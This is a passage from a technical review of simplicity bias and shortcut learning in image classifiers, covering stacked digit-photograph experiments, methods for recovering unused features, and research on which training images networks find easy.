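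The other score, 93.65%, measures how consistently the photograph determines which of the digit's two possible labels the network chooses. For each class of photograph, Du takes the more common of the two labels that the digit allows and calculates how often the network chose it. Du then rescales this share so that an even split scores 0% and complete consistency scores 100%. A score of 93.65% therefore means the network gave the more common label about 96.8% of the time. The label does not have to be right, so a dog called a cat because it came with a one still counts as consistent.

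Each pair contains one vehicle and one animal. Once the network had used the digit, it only needed to tell vehicles from animals, which is much easier than telling cats from dogs. Consistent with this, the network correctly labelled 96.83% of test images as vehicle or animal, close to the 98.30% for a network trained on the photographs alone.

This probably also explains why last-layer retraining only partly fixed the problem when Du tried it. The method, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, retrains only the network's final layer, using images in which the digit no longer predicts the label. It raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, well short of the 87.75% for the network trained on photographs alone. Du suggests that the middle layers had lost some information about the photographs.

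The retrained network correctly distinguished vehicles from animals, as it had needed to in training, in 97.55% of images. Within those, it chose the right one of the two vehicles or two animals about 70% of the time, compared with 89% for the network trained on photographs and 50% for guessing. It was poor at this second distinction, which the digit had made unnecessary in training.

Du also reversed the roles by making the digit the label. Du paired automobiles with a one or a two and cats with a seven or a nine, so the photograph narrowed the choice to two digits and the digit determined the label. The network scored 99.24% when the pairings were broken, and the score for consistency within pairs fell to 0.93%, so it ignored the photograph. A component that narrows the choice is useful only if the network learns it before the component that determines the label.

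The pattern extends to three levels. Du combined white corner patches, digits and photographs so that the patch narrowed the choice to two digits and each digit narrowed it to two photographs. The network used them in order of difficulty, from patch to digit to photograph. A fully connected network with ten hidden layers behaved similarly.

In another test, Du inverted the colours of the digits zero to four and left five to nine unchanged. The network then consistently answered zero to four on a white background and five to nine on a black one. When threes and fours appeared on a black background, it called most threes fives and most fours nines. The network prioritised the background over the digits' shapes, even though the shapes were not very hard to learn, since weighted sums of the pixels can nearly separate the digits.

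Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the photographs, while Du's used them, because the digit gives less information about the class in Du's task, where it only narrows the four classes to two. Guessing among the four classes gives a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Using the digit lowers the loss to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the minimum for any rule based only on the digit. Every training image therefore continues to supply a large gradient for learning the photograph. Du also sees no conflict with the earlier results, and compares relying only on the easier component to a decision tree with a single level.

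### When two components are about equally easy

A classifier can also use both components when each predicts the label. In the two-component linear classifier, for example, a component 90% as strong as the other would contribute 45% of the logit.

The 2023 blog post *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* predicts that networks will learn both of two possible solutions, at least in part, whenever the two are similarly complex. It argues that gradient descent takes whatever small improvement is available next. Finding 20 correct parameter values at once is exponentially harder than finding 10 and then another 10. If each parameter had two possible values, finding all 20 at once would mean searching about a million combinations, while finding each group of 10 would mean searching about a thousand. Two simple partial solutions are therefore easier to reach than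 one solution that only works when complete, even if the single solution is simpler overall.

The post tests this with images that combine handwritten digits and patterns, using a set-up described in an earlier post, *decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*. The patterns were random black-and-white 6-by-6 grids, each given a random label from zero to nine and enlarged to the size of an MNIST digit. Each training image was the pixel-by-pixel average of a digit and a pattern with the same label. A network could learn the patterns only by memorising them, and the two tasks were designed to have roughly the same complexity.

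A convolutional network trained on these mixed images classified about 95% of them correctly. It also scored above 50% on digits alone and on patterns alone, where guessing would give 10%, so it had learned a good deal about both.

The authors then tried to disable one ability without harming the other, by changing the network's parameters directly. This steering test uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in parameter space along which the loss curves most sharply, so a step in one of them does a lot of damage. To disable the patterns, they took a leading direction $v$ for the loss on patterns and removed from it everything that overlapped with the leading directions for the loss on digits, which form the rows of a matrix $V$:

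$$\Delta\theta = t\,(I - V^{\top}V)\,v$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters and $t$ sets its size. After this change, the loss on digits alone had barely moved and the loss on patterns alone was high. The loss on mixed images also rose, to about a tenth of the loss on patterns. If the network had been using only the digits to classify mixed images, disabling its use of the patterns should not have affected that loss.

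The post uses a calculation to show why a second solution is still worth having. Suppose each solution is certain about 90% of images and guesses among ten classes on the rest, and that their failures are independent. Each alone has 91% accuracy and an average loss of $0.1 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.23$. Together they fail on only 1% of images, which reduces the average loss to about 0.023.

The steering test is weaker evidence than it looks because it used a network also trained on the separate digits and patterns, to get a clearer signal. That network had to learn both. A network trained only on mixed images reportedly behaved similarly in quick checks, but the main evidence about ordinary training is the two scores above 50%.

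Equal difficulty may not fully explain those scores, either. Averaging a digit with a pattern makes both harder to read, and the network's 95% accuracy on mixed images is lower than networks normally reach on MNIST. If neither component was fully legible in the mixture, using both would have lowered the loss for the same reason as in the calculation above. In Murali and colleagues' stack of a corner patch and a digit, the halves did not overlap, so neither obscured the other. The network's use of the digit still varied widely between runs, so similar difficulty does not guarantee that a network uses both components.

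### When the label requires both parts

A network has to use both parts of an image if the label depends on both. *StackMix* (Chen, Sinha and Kyrillidis, 2020) joins pairs of photographs and uses the average of their labels as the target. An image of a cat above a truck, for example, has the target "half cat, half truck". With ten classes, a network that used only one photograph could not get its loss below about 1.79, while one that used both could reach 0.69.

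The networks did learn to use both photographs. When Chen and colleagues kept one photograph in the same class and varied the class of the other, the network's internal activity formed separate clusters for the different classes. They wanted to improve ordinary classification, which they tested by stacking each test image with itself. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the error fell from 42.03% to 38.79%. Training on stacks of two copies of the same image gave 42.11%, so the improvement came from stacking different photographs. On the much larger ImageNet, though, the two kinds of stack gave almost the same error, 23.26% and 23.28%.

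The two photographs in these stacks are equally hard, so StackMix doesn't show what happens when a network must learn an easy and a hard feature together. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this by giving the network a separate output for each feature. In the simplest case, the easy feature was the value of one input and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. A fully connected network eventually got both right on every new example.

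Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer's activity they could predict from each feature's value. The easy feature still accounted for far more than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

They then trained some networks on the hard feature first, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in many ways. When they counted variation due to any pattern in the four relevant inputs, not just the final odd-or-even value, the gap disappeared for networks that had learned the hard feature first.

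A feature that accounts for little of a network's activity may still fully control one of its outputs, which matters when interpreting tests of that activity. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this by shifting the activity along the direction for one feature. The shift reversed the network's answer for that feature and left the other answer unchanged. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one.

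A feature that is harder to learn can still account for a larger share of a network's activity. Networks trained to classify an object's colour, texture and shape learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Colour dominated the activity of plain convolutional networks, but shape dominated in ResNets.

Lampinen and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the internal activity of networks that had learned both features. The new label depended on both features, which were equally predictive. The classifiers relied on the two equally when both were weakly predictive, but mostly on the easy one when both were highly predictive. So even after a network has learned the harder feature, a classifier trained on its activity may neglect that feature if the easy one is nearly enough to predict the label.

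### How much the harder component can add

These experiments differ in how much the harder component could lower the loss once a network fully uses the easy one. This amount can be calculated from how the researchers built the data, assuming that the photographs determine their labels perfectly.

| Training data | Loss the harder component could remove | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| Digit and photograph, always matched (Shah and colleagues) | 0 | Almost nothing from the photograph |
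| Digit matched in 99% of stacks (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 0.06 | The harder half, well |
| Noisy linear coordinate and slabs (Shah and colleagues) | 0.07 | Nothing from the slabs |
| Digit matched in 95% of stacks (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 0.20 | The harder half, well |
| Easy feature 80%, XOR feature 90% (Hermann and Lampinen) | 0.25 | Relied more on the easy feature |
| Easy feature 65%, XOR feature 90% (Hermann and Lampinen) | 0.34 | The XOR feature, with some use of the easy one |
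| Digit narrows the choice to two photographs (Du) | 0.69 | The photograph, as far as needed |

Networks relied only on the digit where the photograph could add nothing, and they used the harder component where it could remove a lot of loss. Between these extremes, the size of the possible gain doesn't determine whether networks use the harder component. The possible gain is almost the same in the 99% stacks as in the noisy slab data, but the results were opposite.

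One likely reason is that early gradients barely point towards a slab or XOR feature, whereas photographs provide useful gradients from the start. A linear classifier does better than chance on photographs, so a network can gradually improve its use of them.

The other way for a network to reduce the remaining loss is to memorise examples. Hermann and Lampinen's network had only 256 examples, so when the easy feature was right 80% of the time, it was wrong on about 50 of them. Memorising those may have been easier than finding the XOR pattern, as with the ambiguous points in the noisy slab data. In Du's experiment, the digit did not determine the label for any of the 20,000 training images, and learning to tell vehicles from animals was far easier than memorising the label of each image.

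## Whether the unused component can be recovered

If a randomisation test shows that a network's answers don't depend on the photograph, the network may never have learned to tell automobiles from trucks, or it may have learned the difference without using it to answer.

The difference shows up at the last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers $h$, called its features or representation, and the last layer computes the logit as a weighted sum, $w \cdot h$. As before, let $s$ be +1 or −1 for the digit and $c$ be +1 or −1 for the photograph. If $h = (s, c)$ and $w = (3, 0)$, the logit is $3s$, so redrawing the photograph doesn't change it, even though $h$ contains the photograph's class. If $h = (s, s)$, the logit again depends only on the digit, but now no choice of weights could make it depend on the photograph.

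A randomisation test gives the same result for both networks because it measures only reliance, which is how much the output changes when a component changes. To tell the networks apart, researchers measure decodability, which is how well a separately trained classifier can predict the photograph's class from $h$.

### Retraining the last layer

The usual test is to retrain only the last layer, on stacks in which the digit no longer predicts the label. The new layer can only reweight existing features. If $h = (s, c)$, it would put all its weight on $c$ and classify every photograph correctly, whereas if $h = (s, s)$, its accuracy would stay at 50%.

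Kirichenko and colleagues ran this test on a ResNet-20 with three datasets of stacked images. The top half was always a handwritten zero or one. The bottom half was a seven or nine in the first dataset, a coat or dress in the second, and a car or truck in the third.

When the digit matched the label in every training stack, retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the worst group of test stacks from 0% to a high level for the sevens and nines and the clothing, but not for the cars and trucks. When the digit matched in only 99% or 95% of training stacks, retraining worked for all three and brought accuracy close to that of a network trained without the digit.

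For two of the three datasets, then, a network that seemed to ignore the bottom half completely had features that could classify it. Kirichenko and colleagues see no contradiction with Shah and colleagues, who had tested only what the output depends on. For the stacks that Shah and colleagues used, with photographs and a perfectly reliable digit, the retraining test suggests that the network had failed to learn much of the harder half, in addition to not using it.

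Even if the bottom half can be decoded accurately, the network may not have learned the features from it. The filters a convolutional network develops for the strokes of a zero or one also respond to the strokes of a seven and the outline of a coat. Kirichenko and colleagues ran an additional baseline and concluded that the representation was non-trivial, but some of it could still be a by-product of learning the digit.

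Features can also come from earlier training. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. When the background always matched the type of bird in training, accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%. Without retraining, the same network scored 94% on birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% scored by a network trained on grey backgrounds. But this network had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes many birds, so it probably had good bird features before training on Waterbirds.

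Last-layer retraining also requires the experimenter to know which component is wanted. The new layer has to train on images in which the unwanted component does not predict the class, and someone must collect or label those images.

### How much is missing from the features

Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how much of the problem lies in the last layer and how much in the features. In training, they always paired each of the ten digits with the same one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Unusually, their network had two separate ResNet-18 feature extractors, one for the digit and one for the photograph. Each fed 512 features into a shared last layer. The photograph's features therefore could not be a by-product of learning the digit.

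To test how well the network could classify by the photograph, they replaced the digit's 512 features with their average over all digits. This test is more sensitive than using a random digit, because the digit can no longer outweigh the photograph. The earlier $3s + c$ network would score 100% on it, because the logit becomes $c$, although it scores only 50% when the digit is random. A network can therefore score fairly well on this test even if the photograph has very little influence on its output for normal stacks.

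| Training | Accuracy from the photograph |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.9% |
| New last layer, same data | 52.7% |
| New last layer, same data, with reconstruction penalty | 59.1% |
| New last layer, digits randomised | 65.1% |
| Reconstruction penalty on the last layer, then on the extractors | 68.1% |
| The same, then a new last layer with digits randomised | 77.4% |
| Whole network trained with digits randomised | 88.5% |

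Ordinary training left the network 36.6 points short of what the same design could achieve. Retraining the last layer with random digits recovered 13.2 of these points, so roughly a third of the shortfall was information that the features contained and the last layer did not use. The other 23.4 points were missing from the features, at least in any form that a weighted sum could read. (In Du's experiment, where the digit only narrowed the choice, the two parts were about equal.)

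The new last layer trained on the original data barely helped, so the problem was not just that training had left the old layer with a poor solution. Given these features and perfectly matched stacks, training produces a layer that relies on the digit every time. Addepalli and colleagues explain this with the feature replication hypothesis, according to which a network stores a simple feature many times and a complex one only a few times. In a small network trained on coloured digits, 26 of the 32 units in the last hidden layer responded to colour and only 4 to shape, although colour was the less reliable clue.

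If one feature appears $d$ times and an equally strong one appears once, the max-margin solution for the last layer gives every unit the same weight ($2/(d+1)$ in their example), so the copied feature contributes $d$ times as much to the logit as the other. This matches the two-component linear classifier, where each component's contribution was proportional to the square of its strength, because $d$ copies are equivalent to one feature that is $\sqrt{d}$ times as strong.

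The reconstruction penalty counteracts the copying. A second small network $T$ tries to rebuild all the features from the logits alone, and the training loss includes its error:

$$\lVert h - T(W^{\top} h) \rVert$$

Here $W$ holds the last layer's weights. If the last layer passes on only the digit, $T$ cannot reproduce how the photograph's features vary, and the penalty stays high. Addepalli and colleagues measure the error by the worst-reconstructed feature, so many copies of the digit don't lower the penalty. In their two-feature example, they prove that the copies then get the same total weight as the single feature.

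They applied the penalty to the last layer first, then froze that layer and retrained the extractors with the same penalty. Without freezing, the extractors could satisfy the penalty by producing only one simple feature, which is easy to rebuild. Together the two steps raised accuracy from 51.9% to 68.1%, and the digit remained just as usable (99.5% with the photograph's features averaged out).

The method uses only the original stacks and doesn't require knowing which half is wanted. It also improved the features, since a last layer retrained on random digits reached 77.4% instead of 65.1%. The separate extractors make this a favourable case, though, because in an ordinary network the two halves compete for the same filters.

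### Features that fade

The features of a more ordinary network seem to have contained less information about the photograph. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* describes a ResNet-18 trained for 256 epochs on ten-class stacks with perfect pairing, starting from weights 32 times smaller than usual. At intervals during training, a new linear classifier was trained on stacks with random pairings to predict the photograph's class from the last layer's features. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Linear classifiers trained the same way to predict the digit reached about 99%.

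The accuracy also fell late in training, by 8.1 points between epochs 64 and 256. Similarly, the paper's theory predicts that a two-layer network trained forever on a particular XOR-like pattern "forgets" all features except those it learned at the beginning.

The theorem describes forgetting in the *direction* of the parameters, meaning the parameters divided by their overall size. The favoured features keep growing, so everything else shrinks towards zero relative to them, but it needn't disappear in absolute terms.

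The experiment supports this interpretation. Accuracy dropped by 8.1 points when the new classifier had a mild penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, accuracy didn't drop, but the classifier's weights became about 50 times larger. A feature that is 50 times weaker needs a weight 50 times as large to contribute the same amount, which makes a penalty on squared weights 2,500 times as large. The information was still there late in training, but it was so weak that a normally trained classifier would not use it.

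The drop was smaller, 6.4 points, when the network started from weights of normal size, and it disappeared when 5% of the training digits could mismatch. Both results fit the theory, but weight decay, which was part of the training recipe, could also explain them more simply. Weight decay shrinks any weight that the gradient doesn't keep restoring, and once a perfectly predictive digit has removed the loss, the gradient no longer restores the weights used to classify the photograph.

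Information can also fade from layer to layer within one trained network. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) used two classes of images, each image stacking a digit and a photograph. They trained linear classifiers to identify each half from different layers of a ResNet-50. The photograph was partly decodable in the early layers and much less so in the later ones. A poor result from last-layer retraining therefore doesn't show that the whole network lacks the information. Similarly, in Hermann and Lampinen's XOR experiments, the individual input values remained decodable but their combination did not.

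### Blocking the directions a network uses

Yunis got a network to use the photograph without changing the images or labels. The method rests on the singular value decomposition, which writes a layer's weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part responds to one direction $v_i$ in the layer's input and produces one direction $u_i$ in its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. Yunis treats the strongest parts as the features the network has learned, and defines simplicity bias as the tendency to rely on a few strong parts.

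The procedure trains a network on the two-class stacks, records the three strongest input directions in each layer except the last, and discards the network. A new network then trains from scratch, but every update leaves out the recorded directions:

$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I - V V^{\top})$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions recorded so far. The new network's three strongest directions are added to $V$, and the process repeats with another network for up to 50 rounds.

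In the first round the network relied entirely on the digit, as in every other test of these stacks. The strongest parts of its first layer looked like digit detectors, with little signal in the photograph's half. In later rounds these parts responded to finer and finer detail in the digits, and then to the photograph. Eventually, swapping the photograph for one of the opposite class caused errors on more than 70% of stacks, while swapping the digit caused errors on fewer than half. Accuracy on ordinary stacks fell at the same time, because the photographs are harder to classify.

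This shows that a small fully connected network can learn to use the photograph from perfectly matched stacks. It is not evidence that the original network had learned the photograph without using it, because each round starts with fresh weights. Blocking enough directions makes the digit unusable, so the late rounds resemble training on stacks with a badly damaged digit. But the blocking has to target the right directions. When Yunis treated all of a layer's weights as one long list and blocked directions in that much larger space, the networks still did not use the photograph.

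To check for information that the output might not reveal, Yunis also trained a classifier to read the photograph from the middle layers of five networks at once. It scored 65.1% for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for networks from late rounds. The late figure varied by about 3.9 points, so the difference is suggestive at best. The difference is also much smaller than the change in reliance, which went from none to most of the answer. The early figure may be a poor measure of what those networks had learned, since Yunis notes that the classifier was almost as powerful as the networks and probably did some of the learning itself.

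The procedure can be run without knowing which half is wanted, but someone has to decide which round's network to keep. It also failed on a larger network. On a test of how well features learned from ImageNet transfer to other photographs, ten ResNet-18s trained this way scored 30.4%, against 29.8% for ten trained independently. Yunis suspects that the larger networks relearned the same features in a rearranged form, which would satisfy the constraint without adding anything new.

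### Training networks to differ

A simpler idea is to train several networks from different random starts and combine their answers, in the hope that some of them will use the photograph. Another is adversarial training, which uses images with small changes chosen to cause errors. This might reward a network for learning the photograph, because a network that used both halves should be harder to fool. Both methods can be used without knowing which half is wanted. Shah and colleagues tried both, and according to Teney and colleagues neither reduced the bias. Combining networks can't help if they all rely on the digit.

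Teney and colleagues instead forced the networks to differ. They trained 32 copies in parallel on the four-block collages and compared their input gradients, which show how much each pixel would change a network's top score. If two networks both classify by the handwritten digit, both have large gradients in that block. The training loss therefore included a penalty for every pair of networks $g_i$ and $g_j$ whose gradients pointed the same way:

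$$\lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_k \nabla g_i(x_k) \cdot \nabla g_j(x_k)$$

The inner sum runs over the training images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the accuracy of the best network for each block when the other three were random.

| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 networks, different random starts | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
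| With dropout | 98.7% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| With a penalty on large logits | 99.1% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| Diversity penalty, 8 networks | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Diversity penalty, 32 networks | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Diversity penalty, 96 networks | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Only this block informative in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

With 32 networks, the diversity penalty recovered about 80% of the missing accuracy on house numbers and 60% on photographs. Picking the best of many networks can inflate a score, but the ordinary networks were picked the same way and stayed near 50%. Since the architecture and the collages were the same, the ordinary networks must have failed to use these blocks because of the solution that training settled on, not because the blocks were too hard to learn alongside the digit.

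Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had a small effect. The penalty on large logits had no effect, although it had restored the curved boundary in the crescents experiment. The penalty's failure here is a problem for the gradient starvation theory, though it may have failed because it can rebalance existing features but doesn't help a network build new ones.

Each network trained with the diversity penalty usually specialised in one block. Training therefore doesn't require knowing which block is wanted; that matters only when choosing a network afterwards. To make that choice, Teney and colleagues suggest using a small set of images in which the clues indicate different classes, or having an expert look at which pixels each network responds to.

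### Erasing the easy feature

Tiwari and Shenoy tried to remove the easy component inside a single network. Their method, the feature sieve, attaches a small auxiliary network to one of the middle layers and alternates between two training steps. In the first step, the auxiliary network learns to predict the label from that layer's existing features, while the main network stays unchanged. Because the auxiliary network is small and attached early, it should find only simple features. In the second step, the auxiliary network is fixed, and training changes the layers below it until it predicts all classes with equal probability. This erases the features it was using, so the later layers have to rely on other features.

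Layer-by-layer decoding suggests that the mechanism works as intended. The sieve suppressed the digit in the early layers, and the photograph became easier to decode in the later ones.

The effect on the output was much weaker. With the digit randomised, the sieved network scored 62.4% (± 4.6 points), compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. With the photograph randomised, it scored 48.9%, so it had almost completely stopped using the digit but had not become a good classifier of photographs.

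Even the four-point gain is doubtful. Tiwari and Shenoy chose the settings using validation stacks with random digits, which reveal that the photograph is wanted. The score for ordinary training was 58.1% with these validation stacks but 49.2% with ones that favoured the digit, so the choice of validation data made more difference than the sieve did. When the validation stacks favoured the digit, the sieved network followed the digit instead, scoring 99.8% with random photographs. The sieve itself doesn't need to know which component is wanted, but in this experiment the validation data supplied that information. (On some other datasets, the researchers chose the settings without it.)

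### Giving each part its own place

SpliCER, the method in *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging*, penalizes a network for leaving out part of an image. It applies to self-supervised learning, in which a network trains without labels, typically by learning to give two altered copies of an image similar outputs. Although there is no label for the digit to predict, the same problem can occur because a network can match the copies using simple features alone.

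During training, SpliCER splits each image into parts and gives each part to a separate network. It also divides the main network's output for the whole image into chunks, and trains each chunk to match the output for one part. The main network can't meet this objective by encoding the easy part in every chunk. After training, the main network needs only the whole image.

The paper tested this on tissue images with a separate channel for each of several proteins. On a task that depended on subtle features of T cells, a type of immune cell, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 81.4% with one standard self-supervised loss and from 55.4% to 84.7% with another. Accuracy on a simpler task, classifying general cell types, hardly changed.

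A comparison method was also given the separate parts, but it matched all of them to the whole output instead of to separate chunks. With the first loss, it scored only 52.2% on the T cells. According to the paper, a feature present in only one part worsens the match with all the others, so training pushes the network to drop it. Reserving part of the output for the harder part helped, while showing that part to the network separately was not enough.

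SpliCER requires the user to specify where the parts of an image are, but not which part is wanted. This is easy for protein channels, or for a stack with a digit on top. It would be harder for two properties of the same object, such as colour and shape.

### What decides between unused and unlearned

Whether the harder component can be recovered seems to depend mainly on how much the network learns about it before the easy one brings the loss close to zero. Sevens, nines, coats and dresses are easy enough that a network can learn useful features for them in that time, or get those features from the filters it learns for the digit, and it then represents the features without using them to classify. Cars and trucks take longer to learn, and when the digit is perfectly reliable, most of what the network could learn about them never reaches the last layer.

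Mismatching the digits in just 1% of the training stacks made the cars and trucks almost fully decodable. A network can therefore learn a component well and still classify by the digit in most stacks where the two conflict. Last-layer retraining works best in this situation.

"Unused" and "unlearned" are two ends of a scale. Between them, a feature may be faint, or readable in an early layer but not in a late one. How much of it a test detects also depends on how powerful a classifier the test uses. To place a network on this scale, researchers need its accuracy when the digit doesn't indicate the class, its accuracy after last-layer retraining, and the accuracy of the same architecture trained without the digit as a cue.

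Recovering the photograph also doesn't determine which half the network should use to classify the image. Feature reconstruction and SpliCER can make a network keep information from both halves. But if the halves always match in training, the correct label for a zero above a truck has to come from outside the training set, either from mismatched examples, a validation set or a person who knows what the classifier is for.

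## Easy examples within a dataset

Every training image in the stacks and collages contained the same easy component. In an ordinary dataset, some whole images are also easier than others, and according to the claim about examples, a network learns its shortcuts from the easy ones. This claim only makes sense if how easy an image is depends at least partly on the image itself. If different images were easy for each network, there would be no fixed set of easy examples that could cause the shortcuts.

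### Networks largely agree on which images are easy

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many copies of the same network from different random starts. After each epoch, they recorded what share of the copies classified each image correctly. With 27 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, nearly all the copies were right about some images and nearly all were wrong about most of the others. If the copies had learned independently, the share would have been close to the average accuracy for most images. As training went on, more images switched from wrong to right, each in almost every copy at about the same time.

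An image's accessibility score is its share averaged over all epochs, so images that networks learn early have high scores. The scores from two separate groups of ResNet-50s had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older network with nearly twice the error rate, was still 0.87. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

The order depends on more than the images, though. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels, even though the networks still memorised all of them, and it did not appear on some artificial datasets. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers and is not a neural network, learned CIFAR-10 in a rather different order (correlation 0.35). Hacohen and colleagues also found that an image can be easy in one dataset and hard in another.

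The agreement extends to images that networks have never seen. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained 13 variants of ResNet-18 that differed in, for example, optimiser, learning rate and architecture. All 13 correctly classified 48.2% of ImageNet's validation images, and all 13 got 14.3% wrong. The networks averaged 69% accuracy. If their errors had been independent and all images equally hard, all 13 would have been right on only $0.69^{13}$, or about 0.8%, of the images, and there would have been almost no images that all 13 got wrong. Meding and colleagues call this split *dichotomous data difficulty*.

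They then compared 11 very different models, including a vision transformer and a model trained on images with captions. At least 10 of the 11 models were right on 46.0% of the images, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5%. Wrong labels explained only a small part of the failures. When people with no background in machine learning were asked which of two images was easy for networks, they were right 81% of the time.

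### Why an image is easy

An image can be easy because it looks like many others in its class. Kishida and Nakayama (2019), in *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, measured how easy each image was by its loss early in training, averaged over ten runs. The easiest tenth of the images looked alike, while the hardest tenth were varied. Kishida and Nakayama suggest that similar images produce similar gradients, which add up and dominate the early updates. For example, if most of the dogs in a dataset are white, white dogs will be easy and black dogs hard.

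Images in a class may share a background as well as an object. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) ranked images of planes and cars by how hard they were for a network to classify. The easiest planes were in front of plain skies, and the hardest had complicated backgrounds. Some of the hard cars had backgrounds that looked like sky. The easiest planes were probably easy partly because the network used the sky to classify them.

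Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, examined this link in datasets with known spurious features. They measured difficulty partly with EL2N, the distance between a network's output probabilities and the correct answer. On all five datasets they compared, EL2N was much better than chance at identifying images whose spurious feature usually accompanies a different class, such as a waterbird on land. So an image with a low EL2N score often has a spurious feature that agrees with its label. On the more realistic datasets, measures based on an image's distance from similar images, using features from a network trained on other data, were almost no help in finding images where the two disagree.

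Different measures of ease can also pick out different examples. In Kishida and Nakayama's experiments on CIFAR-10, the easiest tenth of images at the start of training and the easiest tenth at the end shared only 13% to 24% of their images, compared with the 10% expected by chance. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) compared two methods for selecting difficult examples in language tasks and found that their selections overlapped little more than random ones. A claim about "easy images" therefore needs to specify the measure and when in training it applies.

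### Giving easy images less weight

Dagaev and colleagues put the claim about examples into practice. Their method first trains a weak network, then gives less weight to the images that network has learned. They tested it on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, adding a shortcut to a random 30% of the training images in each class. The shortcut was either a line of three pixels in the corner, red for one class and blue for the other, or a faint noise pattern over the whole image, different for each class.

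The weak network had one convolutional layer with four channels and no non-linear units. The main network was a ResNet-56 or a VGG-11. After ordinary training, the main network did very well on test images with the shortcut for their class and badly on images with the shortcut for the opposite class. After training with the weights from the weak network, its accuracy was about equally high with a helpful shortcut, a misleading one or none.

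The weights singled out the intended images. From the weights alone, a simple classifier could tell with 91.5% accuracy which images contained the corner line. When the weights came from another ResNet-56 instead of the weak network, accuracy was 70.0%, no better than always guessing that the line was absent, since 70% of the images don't contain it. The ResNet could presumably learn to classify nearly all the images, with or without a shortcut. Its weights reduced the main network's reliance on shortcuts less than the weak network's weights did, and also lowered the main network's accuracy on ordinary images.

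This comparison is evidence against the broad claim that easy images in general teach the shortcut. Giving less weight to easy images worked well only when they were easy for a network too weak to learn much about the objects. If the broad claim were true, giving less weight to the images the ResNet found easy should have worked about as well. The benefit was also smaller for pairs of classes that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that the weak network could learn something about the objects in these pairs, so the method gave less weight to useful images too.

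They also propose using a weak network to check whether a dataset contains a shortcut. On Tiny ImageNet with a distinctive texture added to each class, a weak network reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 8.5% on the ordinary images, a strong warning of a shortcut. On coloured digits, the weak network scored 97.0%, only 2.9 points below a ResNet-56. But the same network also scored 90.8% when trained and tested on ordinary digits, where the only thing to learn was the digit. A high score can therefore mean either that the dataset has a shortcut or that the intended feature is simple.

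### Easy groups and hard groups

Easy images can also affect how well a network learns hard ones. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun took two groups of images, one easier than the other, and trained a network on each group separately. The difference in test accuracy between the two groups is the expected gap, $\tilde{d}$. They then trained a network on both groups together and measured the gap again, $d$. The amplification factor is

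$$k = \frac{d}{\tilde{d}}$$

and a value above 1 means that joint training widened the gap.

In one test, the easy group consisted of flowers and aquatic mammals from CIFAR-100, and the hard group consisted of medium-sized mammals and carnivores. The network had to sort the images into two classes, each containing one easy category and one hard category. The groups were the same size, and an image's group gave no information about its label. A ResNet-18 trained on both groups together learned the easy group faster. It eventually classified every training image correctly, but its test accuracy on the hard group stayed lower than after training on the hard group alone.

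Across 30 such combinations, the ResNet-18 had an amplification factor of 1.19 (± 0.12). A gap of 10 points after separate training would therefore become about 12 points after joint training. LeNet, a much smaller network, had a factor of 0.84, perhaps because it was too weak to do well on either group. For the ResNet-18, the factor peaked early in training and then fell to just above 1. Making the network wider also brought the factor close to 1.

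The effect also occurs outside artificial combinations. When networks learned to estimate age from photographs of faces, joint training widened most of the accuracy gaps between images that annotators had labelled as showing Black people and images of other groups. The researchers had balanced the groups in size and age. Joint training narrowed the gaps for images labelled as showing white people.

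These results show that easy images can gain at the expense of hard ones, but they don't show that easy images teach shortcuts. Bell and Sagun distinguish the two effects and designed their datasets so that group and label were unrelated. The gap in the CIFAR-100 test may also have widened for another reason. Combining the groups puts carnivores and aquatic mammals into the same task, for example, which creates new ways to confuse animals. This could hurt the hard group even if the network gave the easy images no priority.

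### When the object is hard and the cue is easy

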